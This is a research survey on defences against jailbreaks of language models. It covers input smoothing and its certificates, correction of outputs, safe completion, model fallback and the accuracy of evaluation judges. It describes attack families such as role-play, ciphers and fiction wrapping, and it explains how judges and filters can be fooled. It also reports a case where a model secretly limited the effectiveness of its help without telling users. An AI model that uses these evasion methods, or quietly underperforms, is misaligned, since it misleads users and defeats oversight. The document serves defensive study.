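
Suppose that each altered copy of a jailbreak prompt gets a harmful answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. With seven copies, the attack needs at least four harmful answers to win:

Pr(attack wins) = Σₜ₌₄⁷ C(7, *t*) *p*ᵗ (1 − *p*)⁷⁻ᵗ,

where C(7, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of seven. If *p* is 0.3, the attack wins the vote only 12.6% of the time. If *p* is 0.7, it wins 87.4% of the time, and the user would have been safer with a single altered copy.

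| Chance that one copy gets a harmful answer | Attack wins a majority of 7 | Attack wins a majority of 21 | Attack wins all 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 97.4% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 99.7% | over 99.99% | 47.8% |

Voting makes a fairly good alteration work very well but a fairly bad one work very badly, and both effects grow with the number of copies.

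The last column describes a stricter rule under which one refusal is enough to block. This improves the defence at every value of *p*, but it also blocks more harmless requests. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of altered harmless prompts, the strict rule blocks 13.2% of harmless requests, while a majority vote of seven almost never blocks one.

Robey and colleagues tried a variant in which an attack had to succeed on every altered copy of the prompt. Attack success stayed about the same as with a simple majority, and instruction-following matched the undefended model because users got the answer to their original prompt. According to the paper, the system returns this original answer whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. Taken literally, that rule would release the harmful answer to a jailbreak whenever the model refused its altered copies. The low attack success rates in the paper suggest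 that the tested system returned a refusal in such cases.

### What the certificates prove

SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, a formula for the probability that the defence stops a given attack. Let *α* be the chance that one altered copy does *not* lead to a jailbreak. Each copy is then like the toss of a biased coin, and the defence succeeds if at least half of the tosses come up safe:

Pr(defence succeeds) = Σₜ₌⌈ₙ/₂⌉ᴺ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ.

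To calculate *α*, the proof relies on several premises:

- The attack consists of a suffix added to a plain request, and only changes to the suffix matter. Role-play prompts have no such suffix.
- The attack fails if at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed, and succeeds otherwise. Robey and colleagues call such a suffix *k*-unstable.
- The defence changes at least *k* characters in total, and the suffix is at least *k* characters long. A role-play prompt may survive more typos than the defence can add without also ruining harmless prompts.
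- The defence alters each copy independently, and the judge labels every answer correctly. The confused replies that counted as jailbreaks break this premise.

Under these premises, *α* is the probability that at least *k* of the random changes fall in the suffix and replace a character with a different one. If the prompt has *m* characters, the suffix has *s* and the defence picks *M* characters to change, then exactly *i* of the changes fall in the suffix with probability

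C(*s*, *i*) · C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*).

The SmoothLLM paper prints C(*M*, *i*) where it should print C(*s*, *i*). At the paper's average prompt length, with 10% of the characters changed, the printed formula would make *α* close to zero and the defence look useless.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use the correct expression. They also tested whether suffixes really are *k*-unstable, using 500 harmful requests and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It declined gradually, and for suffixes on Llama 2 with random swaps it roughly followed

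success(*k*) = 0.292 · e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

The constant at the end means that about 1.3% of attacks would succeed no matter how many characters were changed. With patches instead of swaps, the constant was 4.3%.

They therefore replaced the premise with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most *ε* once *k* or more characters have changed. In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. The fitted curve gives *k* = 6 for *ε* = 0.05. The chance that at least six changes fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so *α* is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but by their formula two copies give 99.5%.

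That figure is too optimistic, because *ε* describes repeated alterations of *one* suffix, while the curve averages over many suffixes. If the 5% comes from one suffix in 20 that survives every alteration, voting stops 95% of attacks however many copies the defence uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models and attacks, and that the analysis assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

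Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of alteration in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their method, DR-Smoothing, changes random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites. If the vote favours answering, the user gets the answer to the original prompt.

Their theorem says that a vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − *ε* if

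*α* ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/*ε*) / (2*N*) ).

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, *α* must be at least 88.7%. The guarantee therefore covers only prompts that the model already refuses about nine times in ten after one alteration. The exact coin-toss formula gives a minimum *α* of only about 70%, so the bound is stricter than necessary, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. The theorem requires the copies to be independent, but it applies wherever the attack sits in the prompt.

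To show that enough disruption will produce such a high *α*, they assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the share *q* of the prompt that changes: *α*(*q*) ≥ *α*(0) + *Lq*. They call *L* a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant normally sets a maximum rate of change. This argument needs a minimum rate of increase, which nothing in the theorem guarantees.

DR-Smoothing did somewhat better than SemanticSmooth in experiments. When both used learned policies, adaptive PAIR attacks succeeded against DR-Smoothing 22% of the time on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5, compared with 28% and 22% against SemanticSmooth. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded against DR-Smoothing 38% of the time on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5-7B. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those prompts presumably don't meet its condition, but it does mean that "guaranteed"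 is misleading as a description of the whole defence.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds if the attacker replaces at most a fixed number of tokens in the part of the prompt that carries its meaning and leaves the structural tokens unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who wraps a request in a page of fiction, because this breaks both conditions.

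### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested smoothing on attacks that work through their meaning. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

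The attacks' average success rate rose from 13.33% without a defence to 16.00% with semantic smoothing and seven rewrites per prompt. The table also includes SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% of the characters swapped.

| Model | No defence | Semantic smoothing | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, 30B | 56% | 62.5% | 49% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 24% | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0% | 1.5% | 4% |
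| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages come from 80 successful attacks in 600 conversations without a defence and 192 in 1,200 with semantic smoothing. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time, so the audit doesn't show that semantic smoothing makes models less safe. But it gives good reason to doubt that the method helps against such prompts.

For each prompt, the seven answers were usually nearly all safe or nearly all harmful. If the rewrites had acted as seven separate chances to break the attack, many votes would have been split.

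If each rewrite of each prompt sent to Phi-4 had an independent 24% chance of getting a harmful answer, the same as the undefended rate, a majority vote of seven would cut attack success to 6.2%. The measured rate was 32%, which fits much better with the explanation that some prompts still work after almost every rewrite and others after almost none. For Granite, the same calculation predicts 62.9%, almost exactly the measured 62.5%, so that model's average is consistent with both explanations.

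The coin-toss formula may still hold for each prompt separately, with *p* near 0 for some prompts and near 1 for others. The mistake is to treat an average success rate over many prompts as the chance of success for every copy of each prompt. All seven rewrites share the meaning of the original prompt. If that meaning makes the jailbreak work, it will probably work on every copy, and more copies won't help.

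A unanimous vote can still be good evidence about a single prompt. If the model refuses all seven rewritten copies, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate on rewrites of that prompt starts at 59%. With five copies, the interval would start at 48%, so even a unanimous vote wouldn't be enough to show that the model refuses more often than not.

The increase from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is evidence against Lin and colleagues' assumption that disruption raises refusals. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos preserve the meaning but make the text look less like the requests the model learned to refuse. The increase would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number.

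A related method hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps before it answers. This cut attack success from 56% to 28% on Granite, but on Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%. Some kinds of smoothing can therefore work on fluent prompts, but a result on one model is weak evidence about another.

Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defence, so a defence could show a benefit only on Phi-4 and Granite. The audit included no large commercial models and no optimised suffixes, so the earlier results against optimised suffixes still stand. The prompts were not tuned against the defences, and an attacker who tuned them might succeed more often. Pratap and colleagues list only the number of rewrites in their set-up. If they didn't train a policy to choose the rewrites, the closest comparison in Ji and colleagues' work is the random mix, which let through far more PAIR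 attacks than the learned policy.

Rewriting requests can make some disguises less effective and others more effective. Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on models that read images. It cut the success rate of requests hidden in code from 59% to 2%, but raised that of requests hidden in ciphers from 1% to 10%. Overall, 81% of harmful requests still got through in at least one disguise.

### The cost of a vote

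SmoothLLM with ten copies of the prompt has the target model write ten answers instead of one. SemanticSmooth also needs a rewrite and a judgement for each copy, so it makes about 30 model calls per prompt.

The delay depends on whether the hardware can process the copies together. Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt on Vicuna with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds for DR-Smoothing with ten copies and 0.7 seconds with one. With two copies, DR-Smoothing took 1.6 seconds and still kept the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama 2 at 1% or less.

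Character changes do the most damage to harmless requests. In Ji and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM's swaps cut the share of instructions followed from 46.8% to 18.7% on Vicuna and from 60.8% to 38.3% on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues found smaller losses on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when they used 20 copies of each prompt and changed a patch of 5% of the characters in each copy.

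Details of format can easily be lost when words are changed at random. Lin and colleagues asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lower case, but after such changes the model wrote a good letter with capitals in it.

DR-Smoothing avoids this loss by answering the original prompt, so any accuracy it loses should come from refusing harmless requests after the vote. The share of instructions followed fell from 38.1% to 36.7% on Vicuna and from 36.6% to 33.6% on Llama 2. If the system was equally likely to refuse prompts the model would have got right and prompts it would have got wrong, it refused about 4% of harmless prompts on Vicuna and 8% on Llama 2.

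Users also have to wait before they see any text. The system can't display an answer as the model writes it, because it must first judge enough copies to settle the vote on whether to answer or refuse.

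## Rewriting or replacing an answer instead of refusing

Most of the defences described so far give the user either the model's own answer or a refusal. A defender can also replace a harmful answer with something else. There are four ways to do this, and they are easy to confuse because none of them gives the user a refusal.

| Act | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the answer | The exact wording and any message hidden in it | The meaning, including harmful instructions in plain language |
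| Correcting the answer | Content that the corrector recognises as harmful | Harmful content that the corrector doesn't recognise |
| Generating again until a check passes | Every answer that the check blocks | The jailbreak prompt, and the kinds of harmful answer that the check misses |
| Delivering another model's answer | The first model's answer, with any knowledge only that model has | Whatever harm the second model can and will supply |

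### Paraphrasing and generating again

Paraphrasing an answer destroys a message spelled out by the first letters of a poem's lines, because the new lines begin with different letters. A plain recipe for a poison survives, since a faithful paraphrase keeps every ingredient and step. Private code words often survive too. If an answer calls a reagent a "flavouring" and the paraphrase calls it a "seasoning", the attacker can probably still follow it.

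A paraphrasing model cannot reword an answer written in Base64 without decoding it. If the model copies the string, the message gets through, and if it decodes the string, the attacker receives the instructions in plain language. Paraphrasing therefore needs to be combined with a check of the answer's meaning. Paraphrasing would also spoil harmless answers whose exact wording matters, such as computer code. Published tests have mostly covered paraphrasing prompts, so there is little evidence on how well paraphrasing answers works.

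Generating again leaves the wording alone. In the version that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe, the system discards a harmful answer and asks the model for another, up to *N* times. This can make a defence weaker than a plain refusal would. Let *h* be the chance that the model's answer to a jailbreak is harmful, and *m* the share of harmful answers that the check misses. If the check never blocks a harmless answer, it blocks an attempt with probability *b* = *h*(1 − *m*). With independent attempts, the chance that the user ends up with a harmful answer is

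*hm*(1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᴺ⁻¹) = *hm*(1 − *b*ᴺ)/(1 − *b*).

If a jailbreak produces a harmful answer 90% of the time and a check misses 5% of harmful answers, the attacker succeeds 4.5% of the time when the system refuses after the first block. If the system instead generates a new answer after each block, the success rate rises to 16.9% with five attempts and 31% with no limit, because the check could miss each new harmful answer. For a prompt that produces harmful answers only half the time, the rate rises from 2.5% to at most 4.8%. Regenerating therefore works better against a model's occasional slips than against reliable jailbreaks.

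### Having the model revise its own answer

*Break the Breakout* (Kim, Yuk and Cho, 2024) uses the target model to correct its own answers, a method called self-refinement. A separate scoring model checks the answer without the prompt. If it rates the answer as harmful, the target model writes feedback on the answer and then a new version. The feedback has to begin "The problem with this response is that", because models with little safety training may otherwise report no problem. The cycle repeats until the answer passes the check or the system reaches a limit.

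The researchers collected 619 jailbreak prompts and generated 2,623 answers of up to 128 tokens from each model. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter open model with little safety training, gave harmful answers 74.1% of the time without a defence, 47.9% with SmoothLLM and 2.0% after one round of self-refinement. One round cut the rate for Zephyr, a similar model, from 79.7% to 5.3%.

Most failures happened during the rewriting. The feedback identified the harm correctly, but the jailbreak prompt was still in the model's input and the model followed it again, for instance by opening with "Absolutely!" The researchers therefore put the prompt and the answer into JSON, a format for structured data, so that the model would treat them as text to edit. Attackers use a similar trick when they hide a request inside another task. With this change, 0.5% of Starling's answers and 1.8% of Zephyr's were still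 harmful after one round of feedback and rewriting.

As with the Perspective API filter, these rates are circular, because the same scoring model triggered the rewrites and classified attacks as successful. Replacing every flagged answer with a stock refusal would presumably have reduced the rates to zero, so self-refinement is worthwhile only if its answers are more useful than a refusal.

GPT-4 judged Starling's rewritten answers at least as good as Llama 2's in nearly 78% of comparisons. Llama 2 had much more safety training than Starling, and many of its answers were probably refusals. Three human judges also compared the answers, but they agreed so rarely that the researchers considered their ratings unreliable.

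### A separate model that corrects answers

A defender can instead train a second model to make the corrections. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, fine-tuned small models on a question *x*, an original answer *y*ₒ and a corrected answer *y*꜀. GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators wrote the corrections and left acceptable answers unchanged. Training minimises

−E[ log *μ*(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) ],

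where *μ* is the corrector. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. The team first trained the corrector to copy answers, then to correct them, which worked better than starting with corrections.

Correcting an answer is easier than writing one, so the corrector can be much smaller than the target model. It also doesn't need access to that model's internals. The team built versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without retraining.

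On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by 23.8% on average. The gains were largest for models with little safety training. Alpaca-7B improved by 47% on one set and 71% on the other, while the largest Llama 2 chat model improved by 2.4% and 4.1%.

The paper reports an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the body. The two figures appear to come from different tests. The 68.9% matches the average for empathy and reasoning about dialogues. The 21.9% is more relevant here because it matches the average for the two sets of safety questions.

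Aligner improved the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers by 26.9%, compared with 15.3% when GPT-4 critiqued and revised its own answers. Self-critique improved helpfulness more, by 26.6% compared with 17.5% for Aligner.

The main experiments used harmful questions without jailbreaks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, a later IBM study (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), added attacks, including Base64 and ROT-13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. It compared Aligner with IBM's Granite corrector, which rewrites only the answers it classifies as harmful. The table shows average harm scores from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful) on 313 forbidden requests.

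| Target model | Attack | No corrector | Aligner | Granite corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Base64 | 0.171 | 0.129 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROT-13 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | Base64 | 0.214 | 0.139 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B | ROT-13 | 0.228 | 0.055 | 0.228 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Base64 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.143 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | ROT-13 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.082 |

The Granite corrector made almost no difference, probably because it didn't detect the harm and left the answers unchanged. Aligner has no separate yes-or-no step, and its scores fell in every row. The test can't show whether Aligner broke the encodings or corrected the content. It was also a weak test of resistance to jailbreaks, because the target models had no safety training and gave less harmful answers to encoded requests than to plain ones.

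Aligner also rewrites harmless answers. Azmat and colleagues tested it on a labelled set of answers, many of them to harmless questions that sound dangerous. It substantially changed about 90% of the harmful answers, but 54% of all the answers it substantially changed were harmless. Users may mind a rewrite of a harmless answer less than a refusal, provided the new version is still correct.

Aligner can't start until the original answer is complete, so the user waits for two models in turn. *Stream Aligner* (2025) adapts the method to work one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones.

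### Training the model to give a partial answer

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to limit its own answers, a method called safe completion in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). It has the same aim as a corrector, but it isn't an output defence because no second system changes the text afterwards.

The training examples teach three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

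*r* = *h* · *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but might have *h* = 0.1, so it earns 0.1. A partial answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can within the policy.

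Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about setting off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained either to comply or to refuse, worked out the circuit in full when the question was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

On about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because these models differ in many ways besides their safety training, OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in that respect, one with safe completion and one with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons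 and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These tests didn't include attacks tuned against safe completion.

### When a partial answer still helps

GPT-5's reply to the firework question left out all the numbers. It told the user to get the manufacturer's data sheet and offered to write a circuit model with symbols in place of values. Someone with the data sheet could put its numbers into that model, so the missing values may be only a small obstacle.

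It is harder to judge an answer that gives a procedure for making a toxic substance but leaves out the reaction temperature. Removing the temperature achieves little if it is in a textbook or the reader can easily find it by trial and error. It matters much more if each failed attempt is expensive or dangerous, or gives no clue to what went wrong. The remaining text may also contain the part the reader needed most, such as which reaction to use, and the reader can see from the gap what to look up next.

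General answers are often unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. An automatic grader judged 58% of high-level answers on the risky topic to be unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. The models chose the type of answer themselves and may have reserved high-level answers for the riskiest questions, so making an answer more general could still reduce its danger.

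Users can also ask again, and a number withheld from one answer may appear in the next. When Uppaal and colleagues phrased each question five ways, a model gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers 25% of the time.

Evaluators can easily misjudge partial answers. A yes-or-no judge may count one as a refusal. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's attacks scored 22.6% under yes-or-no judging but 52.7% when partial leaks earned partial credit. A checklist of details gives an answer with nine of ten details 90%, even if the procedure doesn't work without the tenth.

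A better test would measure what people can do with the answer. Evaluators could choose a harmless task of similar difficulty and give one group no answer, one the partial answer and one the full answer, with internet access for everyone. If *S* is each group's success rate, the share of the help that remains is

(*S*(partial) − *S*(none)) / (*S*(full) − *S*(none)).

If people succeed at a task 20% of the time with no answer, 65% with the partial answer and 80% with the full answer, the partial answer keeps three quarters of the benefit. Trials that measure this are slow and expensive. A cheaper first step is to ask a capable model to fill in the missing quantity. If it succeeds, removing the quantity offered little protection, though a determined person might still succeed where the model fails.

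*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tests jailbreaks on questions with known answers, including school mathematics, so evaluators can check whether the model's answers are correct. It found no clear link between how often a jailbreak gets an answer and how much it reduces the answer's accuracy. Automatic harm scores are a poor substitute for checking answers against known ones. On ambiguous questions, Uppaal and colleagues' grader rated harm 0.71 points lower on average than human annotators did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

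### How fallback works

Fallback discards the whole answer, which avoids having to decide which parts are safe. Anthropic uses it for Claude Fable, a family of models it first released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check everything the model reads, including requests, files and search results. They can block an answer before it begins or partway through.

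The system then runs the same request on a less capable Opus model. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, as does a narrow set of requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing chips to train them. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Anthropic describes the blocks as intentionally broad, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August.

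If users turn automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves. If the Opus model's own safeguards also block the request, the user has to edit it and try again.

The system blocks some requests without offering a fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic classes these attempts as distillation, which generally means training another model on a stronger model's output.

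Fallback limits what an attacker gains from the more capable model, but it doesn't prevent harm if the attacker jailbreaks the Opus model and that model can provide enough information to cause it. The choice of fallback model reflects this reasoning. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 handles biology requests without fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could create serious risks. The more capable Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on biology requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

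Attackers can learn from the notice about the switch that a classifier caught them, which helps them find wording that gets through. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated probing more expensive.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5, one of its safeguards took effect without notice to the user. According to the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, Claude would identify requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness". The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that this affected work on training pipelines and chip design, and that critics including the research firm SemiAnalysis called it "secret sabotage".

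Anthropic described a limit on how well the model would help, whereas a corrector changes a complete answer. In both cases, the user may receive a worse answer that looks like the model's best attempt. A researcher who gets quietly weakened code may spend days looking for the fault in their own work, when a visible refusal would have let them use another tool.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

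The argument has some merit, since an attacker who sees every block can search for the boundary, and the defender may have to block many requests that only resemble dangerous ones. But hiding the safeguard makes each false positive more harmful, because the user doesn't know to check the answer or report a mistake. Attackers could also detect the hidden safeguard by comparing Fable's answers with another model's.

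On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting these requests altogether.

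## Measuring whether a defence holds

Evaluators usually test a defence by attacking it and reporting the attack success rate. That rate depends on the defence, how the judge decides what counts as a success, and how hard the attacker tries.

### What counts as a success

Many studies count requests instead of individual answers. If an attacker gets up to *K* attempts at each of *n* harmful requests, the attack success rate is

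ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ J(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢₜ) = 1 for some *t* ≤ *K* ].

The bracket equals 1 if the judge J accepts at least one answer *y*ᵢₜ to the request *q*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot". This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it can count an unhelpful answer as a success because a model can fail to help without refusing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on eight kinds of attack against three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. The table shows the average success rates of two of the attacks.

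| Judge | Translating the request into a rare language | Wrapping the request in layers of fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% | 0% |
| Language model with a scoring rubric | 2.7% | 37.3% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching but last under the rubric. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

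On the fiction attack, the classifier found no successes and the rubric found 56 in 150, which shows that the judges differ in more than strictness. Without human labels for the same answers, we can't tell which was more accurate.

### How StrongREJECT corrected inflated rates

The rubric in that comparison came from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and its example was a cut-off answer that seemed to begin instructions for a bomb. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

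StrongREJECT introduced a new set of requests and a new judge. Older sets had many near-duplicates and some requests that no model could answer. For example, 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, asked how to make a bomb. StrongREJECT's 313 requests are distinct, and evaluators can check the answers because someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

The judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The final score runs from 0 to 1:

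score = (1 − *r*) · (*s* + *c* − 2)/8.

An answer that agrees to help but says nothing useful gets *s* = *c* = 1 and scores 0, the same as a refusal. An answer with *s* = 4 and *c* = 3 scores 0.625.

To check the judge, five people rated 1,361 answers to prompts from 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers took the median rating for each answer. The table compares several automatic judges with these ratings. A positive average error means the judge overstated the jailbreaks' success. The rank correlation, measured on GPT-3.5, is 1 if the judge ranks the jailbreaks in the same order as people and −1 if it reverses the order.

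| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harm | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| The judge used in PAIR | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| Small model trained on the rubric's scores | −0.023 | 0.900 |

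Keyword matching overstated the jailbreaks' success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank them in the wrong order, so a researcher who used it to choose attacks for testing a defence would have picked some of the weakest.

Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on three safety-trained models, and most scored far below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them. But an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model, so the lower scores did not show that the models were safe.

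### How accurate today's judges are

The group that built StrongREJECT also chose what its raters should look for, so an outside comparison is more convincing. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for each.

JADES, a judge that splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each, did best. On the first set of 400 answers, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES's developers created that set, which might have helped it, but it also came first on the second set, which a rival judge's developers created.

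The second set contains 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and only 73 are successful attacks. A judge that labelled every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of a judge here. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single yes-or-no verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the attacks it labelled successful had failed.

Such mistakes matter most when a defence is good. Suppose that an attack really succeeds 1% of the time and that the judge recognises every success but also accepts 5.8% of failures, the rate for JADES on the first set. The measured success rate will be

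0.01 + 0.99 × 0.058 = 6.7%.

Most of the apparent successes would then be mistakes by the judge. The judge would probably make fewer mistakes if nearly every answer were a plain refusal, since those are easy to recognise. Someone still has to read the apparent successes and a sample of the apparent failures before publishing a rate near zero.

### Comparing an answer with an unprotected model's

StrongREJECT uses the same questions to grade every answer. Cunningham and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each forbidden question, equal to half the number of criteria that an unprotected model's answer meets.

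This comparison shows how much of the model's knowledge a jailbreak releases, which a developer needs to know when testing a safeguard. But the score an attack needs rises with the model's ability. If an unprotected model meets 12 of 20 criteria, a jailbroken answer must meet 6 for the attack to count as a success. If the model's successor meets 18, an answer that meets 6 counts as a failed attack, though it would help an attacker just as much. A developer who wants to know whether the danger has grown should also report the raw scores.

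### When the judge is also the defence

In the tests of the Perspective API filter and of self-refinement, the same judge both controlled the defence and evaluated it, so the results left out every harmful answer that the judge missed.

Using a judge that is different from the filter helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of attacks get a harmful answer past the filter, and the judge misses 80% of those answers because its developers trained it on examples similar to the filter's. The measured attack success rate will be 2% instead of 10%.

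Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know Thy Judge* that developers use model judges to score benchmarks, guide automated attacks and guard live systems. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Modifying the answers to attack the judge made some judges label every harmful answer as safe. A jailbreak that shapes an answer so that it gets past the guard may therefore also get it past the evaluators' judge.

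The bias runs in the opposite direction when the same judge guides the attack and then grades it. A program such as PAIR rewrites a prompt until its judge rates the answer as harmful, but the judge may have overrated that answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this "judge-hacking" and describes a cruder version in which the attacker generates answers until the judge wrongly rates one as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate judge for the final score, though they note that they used one model for both jobs in two of the attacks in their own study.

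### Counting partial leaks

A yes-or-no judge has to classify an answer that gives away part of the harmful content as either harmful or safe. In their Four-Checkpoint study, published in February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju instead sorted answers into four levels. Their attacks disguised requests, gave them legitimate-sounding purposes or asked for answers in unusual forms. The percentages below cover all 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

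| Level | Meaning | Share of answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full refusal | 28.7% | 0 |
| 1 | Refusal that reveals some details | about 7% | 1/3 |
| 2 | Most of the requested information | 41.7% | 2/3 |
| 3 | Full compliance | 22.6% | 1 |

Their yes-or-no count includes only level 3, so it gives a success rate of 22.6%. The weighted rate is

22.6 + (2/3) × 41.7 + (1/3) × 7.0 = 52.7%.

Nearly all of the difference comes from level 2. The paper describes 41.7% as the share of all leaks, but the totals add up only if that figure covers only level 2.

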